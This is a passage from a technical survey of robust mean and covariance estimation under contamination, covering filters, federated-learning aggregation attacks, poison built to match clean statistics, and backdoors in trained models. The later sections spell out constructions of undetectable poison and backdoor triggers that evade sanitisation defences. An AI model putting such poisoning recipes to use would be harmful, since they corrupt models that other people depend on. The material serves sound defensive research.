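The figure of 10⁻⁴ understates the effect of contamination. With 19,000 clean points in 100 dimensions, the ordinary sample covariance has a relative Frobenius error of about 0.729. Errors from sampling and from contamination point in nearly perpendicular directions, so their squares add. A contamination error of 0.1, roughly the floor at this ε, would raise the total only to 0.736, an excess of 0.007. By the same calculation, an excess of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a contamination error of about 0.012, which is well below the floor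 but about a hundred times the reported figure.

### How an error can be below the floor

At ε = 0.1, the floor for a Gaussian mean under Huber contamination is 0.14, but the filter's total error was about 0.03. The error can be below the floor because the floor applies only to the worst choice of outliers, and the ones in the experiment were easy to find. In the 400-dimensional test, half of the outliers lay about 10 standard deviations from the mean along the diagonal direction, and the other half about 20. After removing them, the filter averaged almost clean data.

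Outliers closer to the mean would have done more harm, because the filter leaves them in place if they keep the variance below its stopping value. At ε = 0.1, they could all be at one point 2.9 standard deviations away and shift the mean by 0.29, about nine times the total error in the experiment.

One of the covariance tests was easy for a similar reason. It placed every outlier at the exact centre of the clean data. In 100 dimensions, clean points lie about 10 units from the centre, so a filter that checks squared lengths can easily detect points of length zero.

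To find difficult noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues tried several distributions whose points were not obvious outliers, and they report that the choice made little difference to the filter. They conclude that the constants and logarithmic factors in the theory "are often small or non-existent". That is fair for noise fixed in advance, but an adversary who knows the filter's stopping value can cause much larger errors.

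### Genuine points that the filter removes

The same paper includes a test on real genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting these data along their two directions of largest variance gives a rough map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries close together. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added artificial outliers, which ruined the map. The filter restored it, and the method of Lai and colleagues gave a similar but somewhat more distorted map. Pruning and several other robust methods did not restore it. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared the maps by eye, since nobody knows the true covariance of these data.

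The filter also removed some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

This is consistent with the theory, which allows a filter to delete about as many inliers as there are outliers. At ε = 0.05, that would be some 70 of the 1,387 people, enough to include everyone from several countries with few people in the data. Losing them barely affects an estimate for the whole population, but it could leave a study of Turkey with no data. A better filter would not solve the problem, because a small, distant group of genuine points can look exactly like planted ones. Here the country labels showed who was missing, but without such labels someone has to inspect the removed points by other means.

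### Fewer points than dimensions

All the tests above had many more points than dimensions. Anderson and Phillips instead typically used 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% contamination. Their standard outliers formed a tight cluster at distance √d from the true mean, about as far as the clean points are. The table shows average errors over five runs. The filter, entropy scoring and the semidefinite program use stopping rules that allow for sampling noise, since the original rules do worse at these sample sizes. The last row is the expected error of the clean points' mean, √(d/n).

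| Method | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Quantum entropy scoring | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Filter | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Gradient descent on weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| Lai and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Semidefinite program | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |
| Clean points alone | 1.05 | 1.67 | – |

Quantum entropy scoring, which Dong, Hopkins and Li introduced in 2019, is a variant of the filter. It scores each point by its squared distance from the mean in all directions at once, giving exponentially more weight to directions with more variance. It was the most consistent method on Gaussian data. Coordinate-wise medians, trimmed means and the geometric median did about as badly as the sample mean, or worse.

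All five robust methods come close to the error obtained with clean data, but a test of this size is a poor way to measure the unavoidable error, because an additional error of 0.14 would raise the total only from 1.05 to 1.06. The corrected stopping value also lets an adversary shift the mean further without being detected. With 500 points in 500 dimensions, the value is about 6, and by a rough calculation, outliers that shift the mean by 0.6 would go unnoticed.

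Anderson and Phillips also tested an adversary that only deletes the most extreme points in some direction. No method beat the sample mean, and in most settings none matched the average of the original data. Deleting the top 10% of a Gaussian in one direction shifts its mean by 0.195 and lowers its variance from 1 to 0.71, so a filter that checks for excess variance does not detect the deletion. Among their Gaussian tests, only this one produced an error from contamination that no method could avoid, even with many samples.

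The results changed somewhat when the clean data were not Gaussian. For a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the filter and the other leading methods were more accurate than the average of the clean points, because a few extreme values can make even a clean average inaccurate. For a mixture of three Gaussians, the filter became much less accurate as contamination increased. Anderson and Phillips suspect that the filter was deleting one of the three groups of clean points.

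### Embeddings from language and image models

Language models represent each word in a sentence as a vector, called an embedding. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means a piece of land and 400 in which it means an area of study. They computed the word's embedding in each sentence with four small language models, in 384 to 768 dimensions. They then tried to estimate the mean embedding for the land meaning from 400 embeddings, up to 45% of which came from the area-of-study sentences.

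Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the mean of the clean embeddings for all four models. The ordinary filter performed badly and was worse than the sample mean even when every sentence used the same meaning. No method clearly improved on the sample mean in that case.

The likely reason is that the program rescales the data by the average variance per direction. This average is too low for the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so the filter can keep deleting clean points. Entropy scoring uses the same stopping value and also did poorly until Anderson and Phillips added a rule that stops it after it has removed twice the expected share of outliers. The same rule barely helped the ordinary filter.

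They repeated the test with 2,048-dimensional embeddings of cat pictures contaminated with dog pictures, and entropy scoring again came close to the clean mean. With 100 word vectors from an older model, entropy scoring improved on the sample mean but did not match the clean mean. A much simpler method, which makes a rough estimate and discards the points farthest from it, had worked well on the language models but did less well on these two tasks. These outliers were ordinary data of the wrong kind, not points chosen by an adversary, so the results are better evidence about accidental mixing than about deliberate poisoning.

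### The cost of splitting long vectors

Each step of training a neural network averages many gradients, vectors with one entry per model parameter. In federated learning, participants called clients compute these gradients on their own data and send them to a server. A malicious client can send any vector, so the server may use a filter instead of the plain average.

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, measured how much worst-case inputs can bias such filters. In low dimensions, the bias reached the theoretical order of √ε, which is also the order of the floor for data with bounded covariance. For ε = 0.2 and the stopping value they used, their formula gives a bias of about one standard deviation of the clean data.

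In high dimensions, the tested filters split every vector into blocks of 1,000 entries and processed each block separately, which lets the adversary bias every block. Errors in different blocks are perpendicular, so c blocks multiply the error by √c. An image classifier with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks, so its total error is about 18 times that of a single block. The measured bias followed this prediction almost exactly, growing with √d, where d is the number of dimensions, as it would if the server had used a coordinate-wise median.

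With 20 malicious clients out of 100, the attack cut the trained model's accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) from 94% to 7%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and by 62 on small colour photographs (CIFAR10). Earlier attacks had lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. With only five malicious clients, accuracy on the clothing pictures fell by 74 points. When the adversary controlled 20 clients but could see only their updates, accuracy fell by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR10.

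Splitting is used because finding the direction of largest variance takes so long in high dimensions. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core in 10,000 dimensions. The time grows with the cube of the dimension, so 320,000 dimensions would take about 57 days, and the filter may need to do this many times at every training step.

This bottleneck can be avoided with so few vectors, although they argue that it is fundamental. For 100 clients, it is enough to compute the 100-by-100 table of inner products between the centred updates. After scaling, this table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the huge covariance matrix, and it also yields the direction of largest variance. Filling it in takes about 3 billion multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in seconds. Computation is a more serious obstacle when the dimension and the number of vectors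 are both large.

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, use another method to avoid splitting. They randomly project each vector onto roughly 1,250 dimensions, which nearly preserves the distances between vectors, and look for the direction of largest variance there. Their filter stops when the largest eigenvalue stabilizes, so it does not require the clean variance. The table shows test accuracy at ε = 0.2 under the attack by Choudhary and colleagues. The last row is for BERT, a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative.

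| Task | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Filter on blocks | Filter without blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Clothing | 81.1% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment | 94.5% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

The new filter took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with 37 for the block-based filter. Larger blocks would not have been a good alternative, because going from 1,000 to 5,000 entries per block raises the time per step from 35 to 263 seconds but reduces the worst-case bias only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

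The table does not show how much of the improvement came from avoiding blocks, because Lee and colleagues also changed the stopping rule, and the attack was designed for a fixed stopping value. It also does not show how well the new filter would work against an attack designed to defeat it. Without any attack, the filter lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing genuine but unusual gradients, much as the earlier filter had removed people from the genetic data.

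### Constants that the theory leaves out

The multiplier in an error "of order ε" can itself depend on ε. The Tukey median's worst-case error for Gaussian data rises from 2.6ε at 5% contamination to 3.4ε at 20% and 4.9ε at 30%. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* points out that the error is no longer of order ε near the breakdown point.

A filter's error depends heavily on its stopping value. In the bounded-covariance setting, a filter should in theory stop when the largest variance is below 9 times the clean variance, but the programs that Choudhary and colleagues tested used about 4.5 times. The higher value is less likely to remove genuine data but would let an adversary cause roughly 50% more error.

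Proven constants can also be far too pessimistic. Lee and colleagues prove that their filter's expected error is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2)

standard deviations of the clean data, for ε up to 1/12. This is 116 standard deviations at ε = 1/12 and about 900 at ε = 0.01, so the guarantee gets weaker as contamination decreases. The paper calls the error near-optimal because the bound does not depend on the dimension when ε is fixed. The models trained with the filter did far better than such a bound would suggest, but there is no proof that they would do so against every attack.

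The first filter had the opposite problem in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that its theoretical cut-offs were so cautious that a direct implementation often removed no outliers. They replaced the fixed constant in the cut-off with a search for one that removes between 0.5ε and 1.5ε of the points, and they measured distances from the median instead of the mean. These changes greatly improved accuracy, especially for the covariance. The near-zero errors in the 2017 tests therefore came from a tuned program that needs a good estimate of ε, not from the exact algorithm in the proofs.

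## What poison that matches clean statistics can do to an estimate

Most of the outliers in these experiments were easy to find because they raised the variance. An adversary who knows the defence would choose poison that passes it. In-distribution poison is the name for poison that a defence cannot tell from clean data, but it covers several situations. Each poisoned point may look ordinary by itself, the data set may have an ordinary mean and covariance, or the contaminated data may follow a distribution that clean data could have had. Different checks fail in each situation, and poison that is harder to find does not always do less damage.

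The examples below assume 5% poison, clean data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and identity covariance, and enough data to ignore sampling error.

### Points that look ordinary one at a time

Suppose an adversary draws points from the clean distribution in 400 dimensions and adds 0.25 to every coordinate. This shift, a quarter of a standard deviation, is too small to detect in any one coordinate of a single point. The squared distance from the true mean averages 425 for poisoned points and 400 for clean ones, with a standard deviation of 28 among the clean points. A distance cut-off that removes 1% of the clean points therefore removes only about 8% of the poison.

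Poison that shifts each coordinate only slightly gets past range checks, pruning by distance and inspection of individual records. A check of the covariance can detect it, because the small shifts add up to 5 standard deviations along the diagonal, where they raise the variance to 2.19 and move the mean by 0.25.

### Data with an ordinary covariance

The defender doesn't know the true mean, so almost any sample mean looks ordinary. The covariance is a stricter test. To pass it, the adversary can put all its points at the same distance a along one direction and give them ordinary Gaussian values in all the others. The variance along the attacked direction is then

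0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × a².

This equals 1 when a = 1/√0.95, or about 1.03. The cluster lowers the variance because its points have no spread, and raises it because they lie away from the other points. At this distance the two effects cancel, so the covariance matrix is exactly the identity, but the mean has moved by 0.05a, or about 0.051.

No other added poison can move the mean further without raising the variance above 1. Any spread within the cluster adds variance, so the adversary would have to move the cluster closer to the clean mean. If the poisoned points have a standard deviation of 0.8, for example, the distance falls to 0.62 and the shift to 0.031. The poison that produces the Gaussian floor of 0.066, by contrast, raises the variance to about 1.054.

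An adversary that can also remove points can shift the mean much further. It can take the lowest 5% of the points along some direction and move them all to 2.31. Removing the tail shifts the mean by 0.109 and lowers the variance to 0.81, so the adversary can place the cluster farther out without raising the variance above 1. After the move, the mean has shifted by 0.219 in total, but the variance is again exactly 1, so a filter that checks only the variance would not remove any points.

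In both attacks, the cluster can be detected from the shape of the data along the right direction. In the version with added points, a band of width 0.1 around the cluster holds 7.2% of the data, three times the 2.4% expected under a Gaussian. The skewness along that direction is −0.10 instead of 0, a difference of about three times the sampling error with 5,400 points.

Finding the direction is harder. The variance is the same in every direction, so the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix don't show which one was attacked. Random guesses don't help either. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an inner product of about 0.01 with the attacked one, and the skewness is multiplied by the cube of that number, which reduces it to about one ten-millionth. Getting the sampling error down to that size would take about 600 trillion points. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas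 and colleagues compare the search for a non-Gaussian direction to looking for a needle in an exponentially large haystack.

A defender could instead compute all the third moments, the averages of products of three coordinates. In 10,000 dimensions there are about 170 billion of them. Checking them would expose the cluster, but a more careful adversary can match third moments too, then fourth moments, and so on. In the paper on confidence regions with unknown ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues construct added poison that makes up 5% of the data. The poisoned data match the first m moments of N(0, I), although the clean mean differs from zero by an amount of order 1/√m. Ignoring constants, halving the shift that can stay hidden means checking moments up to four times the order. In 100 dimensions there are about 4 million distinct fourth moments and about 10¹⁹ sixteenth moments.

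This also explains why fast algorithms get stuck at an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) when the adversary can remove points as well as add them. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, who proved that statistical query bound, the adversary can combine removals and additions so that the first few moments match those of a Gaussian with a different mean.

Poison can match moments without adding any false points. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) considers an adversary that can only hide values, so every value that remains is genuine. When the clean mean is δ and the adversary hides a small share ε of the values, the visible ones can match the moments of a Gaussian with mean 0 up to an order of roughly (ε/δ)², ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

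### A contaminated distribution that could be clean

An adversary that replaces points can turn N(0, 1) into exactly N(α, 1), and the recipe is simple. For every point x below α/2, it calculates

1 − e^(αx − α²/2),

and with that probability it moves the point to its mirror image, α − x. With α = 0.125, a point at −1 has a 12% chance of moving to 1.125, and a point at −2 has a 23% chance of moving to 2.125. This thins out the left side and fills up the right side by just enough to produce a Gaussian of the same shape with its centre at 0.125. About 5% of all the points move.

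Histograms, tests of normality, moments of any order and every other check on the data now fail to detect the poison, because the result is a clean data set for a different mean. In many dimensions, the adversary does the same along one direction and leaves the others unchanged.

An adversary that only adds points must keep the poisoned density at or above (1 − ε) times the clean density everywhere. The ratio of the N(α, 1) density to the clean density is e^(αx − α²/2), which approaches zero far out on the left. The clean data has too many points in that tail, and the adversary cannot remove them. If the variance is known, the adversary therefore cannot imitate N(α, 1) exactly for any α other than zero.

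Hiding a shift is still possible in practice on a finite sample, because the mismatch can lie where there are no data. With α = 0.0114, the ratio falls below 0.95 only beyond 4.5 standard deviations, and 10,000 clean points have about a 3% chance of including one in that region. With a million points, the shift that can be hidden is still about 0.0095. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, prove that in general this shift shrinks like 1/√(log n).

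Exact imitation becomes possible if the defender doesn't know the variance. Luo and Gao prove this without giving the size of the shift, but a direct calculation supplies it. Let the clean data come from N(0, 1), and let the adversary aim for N(α, v) with v above 1. Taking logarithms, the constraint on the density is

x²/2 − (x − α)²/(2v) − ½·ln v ≥ ln(1 − ε) for every x.

The left side is smallest at x = −α/(v − 1). Substituting this value gives

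½·ln v + α²/(2(v − 1)) ≤ −ln(1 − ε).

Now choose v = 1 + α. The tightest point is then x = −1, and the condition simplifies to

α + ln(1 + α) ≤ −2·ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, α can therefore be almost exactly ε. At ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.052, so by adding 5% of the data the adversary can turn N(0, 1) into exactly N(0.052, 1.052). Other choices of v give practically no improvement. The poison has mean and standard deviation both close to 1, and almost none of it lies near −1, where the constraint is tight.

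Knowing the variance approximately doesn't prevent this. An adversary who may raise the variance by only 2% can still shift the mean by 0.041, and a rise of 0.2% allows a shift of 0.014. Estimating the variance from the same data doesn't help, since 5% added contamination can make any such estimate wrong by 11%. Knowledge of the variance has to come from another source, such as the specification of a measuring instrument.

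When the variance is known, the Gaussian's thin tails stop the adversary. Laplace data, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|), have heavier tails, and shifting them by r never lowers the density by more than a factor of e^(−r). An adversary that adds 5% can therefore produce an exact shifted copy with the same scale for any r up to 0.051. Data spread uniformly over an interval have no tails, and the adversary cannot produce a shifted copy of them because it can't remove the points in the strip at the old edge.

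The table compares the attacks, with each shift measured along the attacked direction.

| 5% poison | Variance | Shift of the mean | Shift of the median | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, about 5 away | 2.19 | 0.25 | 0.066 | the variance |
| Added, in a cluster at 1.03 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.066 | the shape |
| Lowest 5% moved to 2.31 | 1 | 0.219 | 0.126 | the shape |
| Added, giving N(0.052, 1.052) | 1.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | knowledge of the variance |
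| Mirrored, giving N(0.125, 1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | nothing in the data |

The mean does slightly better than the median against the cluster at 1.03, but unlike the median, it has no guarantee unless something also limits the variance.

### Detecting poison, identifying it and bounding its effect

A defender can get a useful answer about how far poison has moved an estimate even when they cannot tell whether the data contain poison or which points are poisoned. These three questions are easy to confuse because finding and deleting the poisoned points would settle all of them.

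It may be impossible to tell whether the data contain any poison, as it is after the mirroring attack. Luo and Gao make the more general point that ε is not identifiable, because the outliers can have any distribution, including the clean one. Poison that follows the clean distribution does no harm.

Even a defender who knows that an attack took place and how it was done may be unable to tell which points are poisoned. After the mirroring attack, about 12% of the points near 1.125 and 23% of those near 2.125 are ones the adversary moved. A point is probably genuine unless it lies more than about 5.5 standard deviations above the centre, where there are almost no points, so deleting suspicious points would mostly remove clean data. This defender could still correct the mean perfectly by subtracting 0.125.

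If ε is at most 0.05 and the clean data are Gaussian, a defender without the recipe can still say that the median is off by at most 0.126. In high dimensions, the variance certificate gives a bound that a computer can check, again without identifying the bad points. Kamath observes that stability also limits the harm from deleting points, which leaves no poisoned point to find.

The bound depends on the limit on ε, which has to come from outside the data. If we assume at most 5% contamination and the data look clean, the bound can be tightened when the adversary can only add points and the variance is known, but it tightens only as slowly as the hidden shift above shrinks. Luo and Gao show that in one dimension, if the adversary can replace points, the interval for the mean cannot shrink to zero width, however many clean points arrive. The same is true if the adversary can only add points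 but the variance is unknown, even if the standard deviation is known to within a factor of two. Both results follow from the exact imitations above, since a valid interval must include every mean that could have produced the data.

A stricter limit on ε can make the interval much narrower. If an audit guarantees that at most 100 of 10,000 points are bad, the contamination is at most 1%, which equals 1/√n, and Luo and Gao's formula gives an interval whose width is of the same order as for clean data.

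Restricting the outliers to shifted copies of clean data, with the same noise, also helps, but less than one might expect. In that setting, not knowing ε doesn't increase the order of magnitude of the error in estimating the mean, but it does increase the order of magnitude of a confidence interval's length. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, prove that if the variance is unknown too, the interval can't be shorter than order σ·n^(−1/8), a length that takes 256 times as much data to halve.

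### Whether undetected outliers matter

Sanitisation, or cleaning a data set before using it, seems hopeless against poison that looks clean. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about language models in *Phantom Transfer*. None of the 11 training-data defences they tested reliably stopped their attack, and they conclude that even someone who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison cannot filter it out.

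In earlier work on estimating means, Diakonikolas and Kane argue that a defender only needs to catch the "consequential outliers", those that act together in one direction. In the worked run of the filter, 10,000 outliers at one spot moved the mean by 1. If they had been at the same distance but in random directions, they would typically have moved it by about 0.01, less than the sampling error of the clean points.

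The reply is convincing for the problem it addresses. In the examples above, undetectable poison moved the mean by at most 0.125, while easily detectable poison would have moved it by 1 or more, so the adversary has to give up most of the damage to stay hidden. *Phantom Transfer* doesn't contradict this, because it measures the behaviour of a trained model and not an estimated mean. Its data sets were also entirely poisoned unless stated otherwise, so no bound for ε below one half applies to them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) also proves that, for some models, one can remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker, without detecting it.

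But whether an error is consequential depends on how the estimate is used. For adult heights, an error of 0.125 standard deviations is 0.9 cm, which hardly matters to a clothing manufacturer but would mislead researchers studying whether heights have risen by half a centimetre. The reply is also weaker for heavy-tailed data, because the unavoidable error is larger and an attack may leave nothing unusual in the data, as in the insurance example.

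The harm also depends on what the user wants to estimate. Suppose that 1% of the points are outliers, half of them at +3.1 and half at −3.1 along some direction. The mean doesn't move, and the variance rises only to 1.086, below the filter's stopping value of 1.138. A filter would therefore leave these outliers in, which does no harm to an estimate of the mean. But the share of points more than 3 standard deviations from the centre rises from 0.27% to 1.27%, so an estimate of how often extreme cases occur would be nearly five times too high.

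## When a small statistical shift still damages a trained model

Training a model involves repeatedly estimating a mean. A loss function measures how badly the model handles one data point, and its gradient gives the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter. Each training step averages the gradients over the data and moves the parameters a little in the direction opposite to that average. Poisoned points contribute misleading gradients, so an obvious defence is to replace the plain average with a robust estimate of the mean.

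### How an error in the gradient affects the final model

*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) applied the mean estimator of Lai and colleagues at every training step. In a linear regression test with 10% contamination, the error in the fitted parameters stayed close to 0.1 as the dimension grew, while the errors of least squares and several other robust methods increased. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) uses the same gradient estimator.

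*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) saves time by filtering less often. It trains the model to completion, runs the filter on every point's gradient at the final parameters, and retrains. It stops when the filter finds nothing to remove.

The guarantee for Sever assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction. A robust mean then has an error e of order σ√ε. Training stops when the estimated gradient is about zero, so the true gradient has length at most about e. How much harm this does depends on the shape of the average loss. Suppose the loss curves upwards by at least ξ in every direction, a property called strong convexity. At a distance r from the best parameters, the true gradient then has length at least ξr, which gives

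r ≤ e/ξ and excess loss ≤ e²/(2ξ).

Ignoring constants, e is about 0.22 when σ = 1 and ε = 0.05. If ξ = 1, the final parameters are within 0.22 of the best ones, and the loss is within 0.025 of its minimum. Errors from successive steps do not accumulate, because the clean data pull the parameters back more strongly the farther they drift from the best ones.

### Where the guarantee weakens

If the curvature ξ is 0.01 instead of 1, the parameters can be off by 22 and the loss by 2.5 with the same gradient error. Logistic regression has this problem because its loss flattens out as the parameters grow, so Prasad and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded region. If the loss is convex but may be flat in places, Sever's guarantee for the excess loss is of order σ√ε times the radius of the permitted region. As ε falls, this bound shrinks more slowly than the σ²ε/ξ bound for strongly convex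 losses.

The variance of the gradients also changes during training. In linear regression, a model far from the solution makes large prediction errors, so even clean gradients vary widely and poisoned ones are harder to detect. When Prasad and colleagues raised the contamination high enough, their method never moved from its starting point.

The number of parameters can affect the bound only through σ. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each gradient entry has variance 1, and any two entries have a correlation of 0.1. The largest variance in any direction is then about 100,000, so σ is about 316. At ε = 0.01 the gradient error σ√ε is about 32, compared with 0.1 if the entries were uncorrelated. Filters that split gradients into blocks add error that grows with the number of blocks.

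Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys of different depths. For these, Sever guarantees only that training ends near a critical point, where the average loss on clean data is almost level. That point may be at the bottom of a valley where the loss is still high, or it may not be a minimum at all. The guarantee also requires the variance bound to hold at every parameter setting that training might reach, which is hard to check for a large network.

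### Poison that passes common filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested poisoned data designed to get past five common filters. Two of the filters measured a point's distance from the centre of its class, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two class centres. The others flagged points that were far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main subspace of the data, or badly fitted by a first model. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before a linear classifier was trained.

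Adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The poisoned points lay close together, so each had near neighbours, and the trained model fitted them well enough that their loss was not high. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. When the attacker did not have the test data, the strongest attack on Enron still raised the test error to 19%.

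In most of the tests, a stronger penalty on large weights made the damage worse, because the model could no longer fit both the clean data and the small group of poisoned points. This happened even though such a penalty limits the influence of any single point.

The same fraction of poisoned data, 3%, did less harm on other data sets. On ten-class MNIST, the error rose from 7.5% to about 15%, and the attacks were also weaker on two other image data sets. Koh and colleagues suspect that Enron and IMDB are more vulnerable because they have more dimensions and their classes are harder to separate. The damage therefore can't be predicted well from ε without also knowing the data and the model.

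Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the Sever defence on Enron with poison from the same line of attacks. With 1% poison, the worst test error was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other defences. With 3% poison, six of 48 attacks raised the error well above 7%, in one case to 13.5%. The first model had classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter could detect them only after it had removed the others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six attacks.

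These results show that filtering gradients can work where cruder filters fail, but nobody had designed the poison to evade Sever, so 7.4% is not a worst case. The theory may not give a useful bound either. For the IMDB classifier, the penalty on large weights guarantees a curvature of only 0.01, so the bound on excess loss at ε = 0.03 is of order 3σ². A classifier with all weights set to zero has a loss of 1, so the bound is useful only if σ² is well below one third.

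### Full control of large linear models

Some robust averages give no protection once a model is large enough. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, studies linear and logistic regression trained with either the geometric median of the gradients or a clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them. Given H honest points and P poisoned ones, an attacker can choose any model it likes and make it a stopping point of the training, provided that the number of parameters D is at least

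169·H²/P².

This is 1.69 million parameters with one poisoned point per 100 honest ones, and about 61,000 with one per 19 (5% contamination).

The proof uses the fact that each gradient pulls on the geometric median with equal strength, and the median lies where these pulls balance. In high dimensions the H honest gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their pulls largely cancel and add up to at most about 13H/√D. The P poisoned points fit the attacker's model perfectly, so their gradients there are zero. They can hold the median at zero if P ≥ 13H/√D, and rearranging this inequality gives the formula. The contamination needed for full control therefore falls like 1/√D as the model grows, just as the geometric median's error in estimating a mean grows like ε√d.

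In linear regression, an attacker can draw the poisoned inputs from exactly the same distribution as the honest ones and manipulate only the labels. A filter that examines only the inputs would not detect the poisoning.

The theorem requires the honest inputs to be spread evenly in all directions and to number at least 6,272·D·ln D, which is about 150 billion in the first example. Hoang also gives a version that replaces this condition with a minimum number of poisoned points. Both versions prove that training will stay at the attacker's model if it gets there, but not that it will get there from any starting point.

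Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, Sever's approach keeps the parameter error at order √ε in any dimension, given enough data and bounded fourth moments. Hoang suggests that no reasonable way of combining gradients may be able to defend high-dimensional learning, which seems too pessimistic in this case. The weakness lies at least partly in the geometric median and the clipped mean, which both ignore the direction of largest variance.

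### An accurate average can hide errors on rare inputs

All the positive results so far limit the average loss over clean data. If poison raises a classifier's error rate by 2.5 percentage points, the extra mistakes may be spread over all inputs, or they may fall on every member of a group that makes up 2.5% of the data. An attacker with specific targets wants the second outcome. A spammer, for example, may only want their own emails to get through. Koh and colleagues cite work in which about 50 poisoned points could be enough to change the answer on a single test example.

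A backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a coloured square. Clean data almost never contain the trigger, so the model's behaviour on inputs that contain it has practically no effect on the average clean loss. Even a perfect guarantee about that average would therefore not rule out a backdoor.

Such poison can get past a robust mean. Suppose a linear model has a weight v for a feature that is 0 in all the clean data and 1 in the poisoned data. Each poisoned point has loss ½(v − 1)², which is smallest at v = 1, while the clean loss does not depend on v. With 1% poison and v starting at 0, the average gradient along v is −0.01, and the variance along v is about 0.01. If the clean gradients have variance 1 in other directions, the variance along v is too small to trigger a filter.

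The estimated gradient is off by only 0.01, but nothing in the clean data pushes v back. The error has the same sign at every step and accumulates until v reaches 1. With a step size of 0.1, v is halfway there after about 700 steps. A tenth as much poison would take ten times as many steps to bring v to the same value. The earlier bound on the parameters is infinite here because the curvature ξ of the clean loss is zero in this direction.

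In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient method needs n clean examples to predict a particular input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N, up to a constant factor. They prove this in several cases, including the classification of Gaussian data.

One proved case is a task where different inputs have unrelated labels, so the model has to memorise each one. With 100,000 equally common inputs, it takes about 100,000 examples to see a given input once. An attacker who cares only about that input needs to alter only its copies, about ten in a training set of a million. For an input that a model can learn from 100 examples, the conjecture puts the limit at around 10,000 altered examples in a set of the same size. The tolerable contamination fraction is therefore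 about 1/n, where n is the number of examples needed to learn the input. Because this fraction differs between inputs, no single ε describes the risk for the whole data set.

A matching defence divides the training set into about N/n parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part, so an attacker needs a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n to change the result. If the conjecture is right, this defence is within a constant factor of the best possible one, as long as the individual models learn efficiently. Wang and colleagues made them learn more efficiently with different data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training images. This doubled the amount of poison the defence could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without loss of accuracy.

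### Backdoors that look like natural features

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) found that backdoors tend to leave a trace in the covariance of a trained network's learned representations, the vectors it computes internally for each image. On CIFAR-10, 250 corrupted training images were enough to make a model misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. Those images are 0.5% of the training set, but if they all carry the same label, they are about 5% of that class. For a defence that examines each class separately, ε is then about ten times larger, which makes the poison easier to find.

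SPECTRE, a defence that Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a robust covariance estimate to make this trace stand out. Suppose that clean representations have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and that 5% of the points are poison, clustered at a distance of 5 along the second axis. The poison raises the variance there only to 2.14, so an ordinary filter, which checks the direction of largest variance, still checks the first axis and misses the poison. Rescaling the data by the sample covariance sets both variances to 1, which hides the poison. Rescaling by an accurate robust estimate leaves a variance of 1 along the first axis and 2.14 along the second, which exposes it. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that filtering can fail to reduce the share of poison if the data is not rescaled or is rescaled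 by an ordinary covariance.

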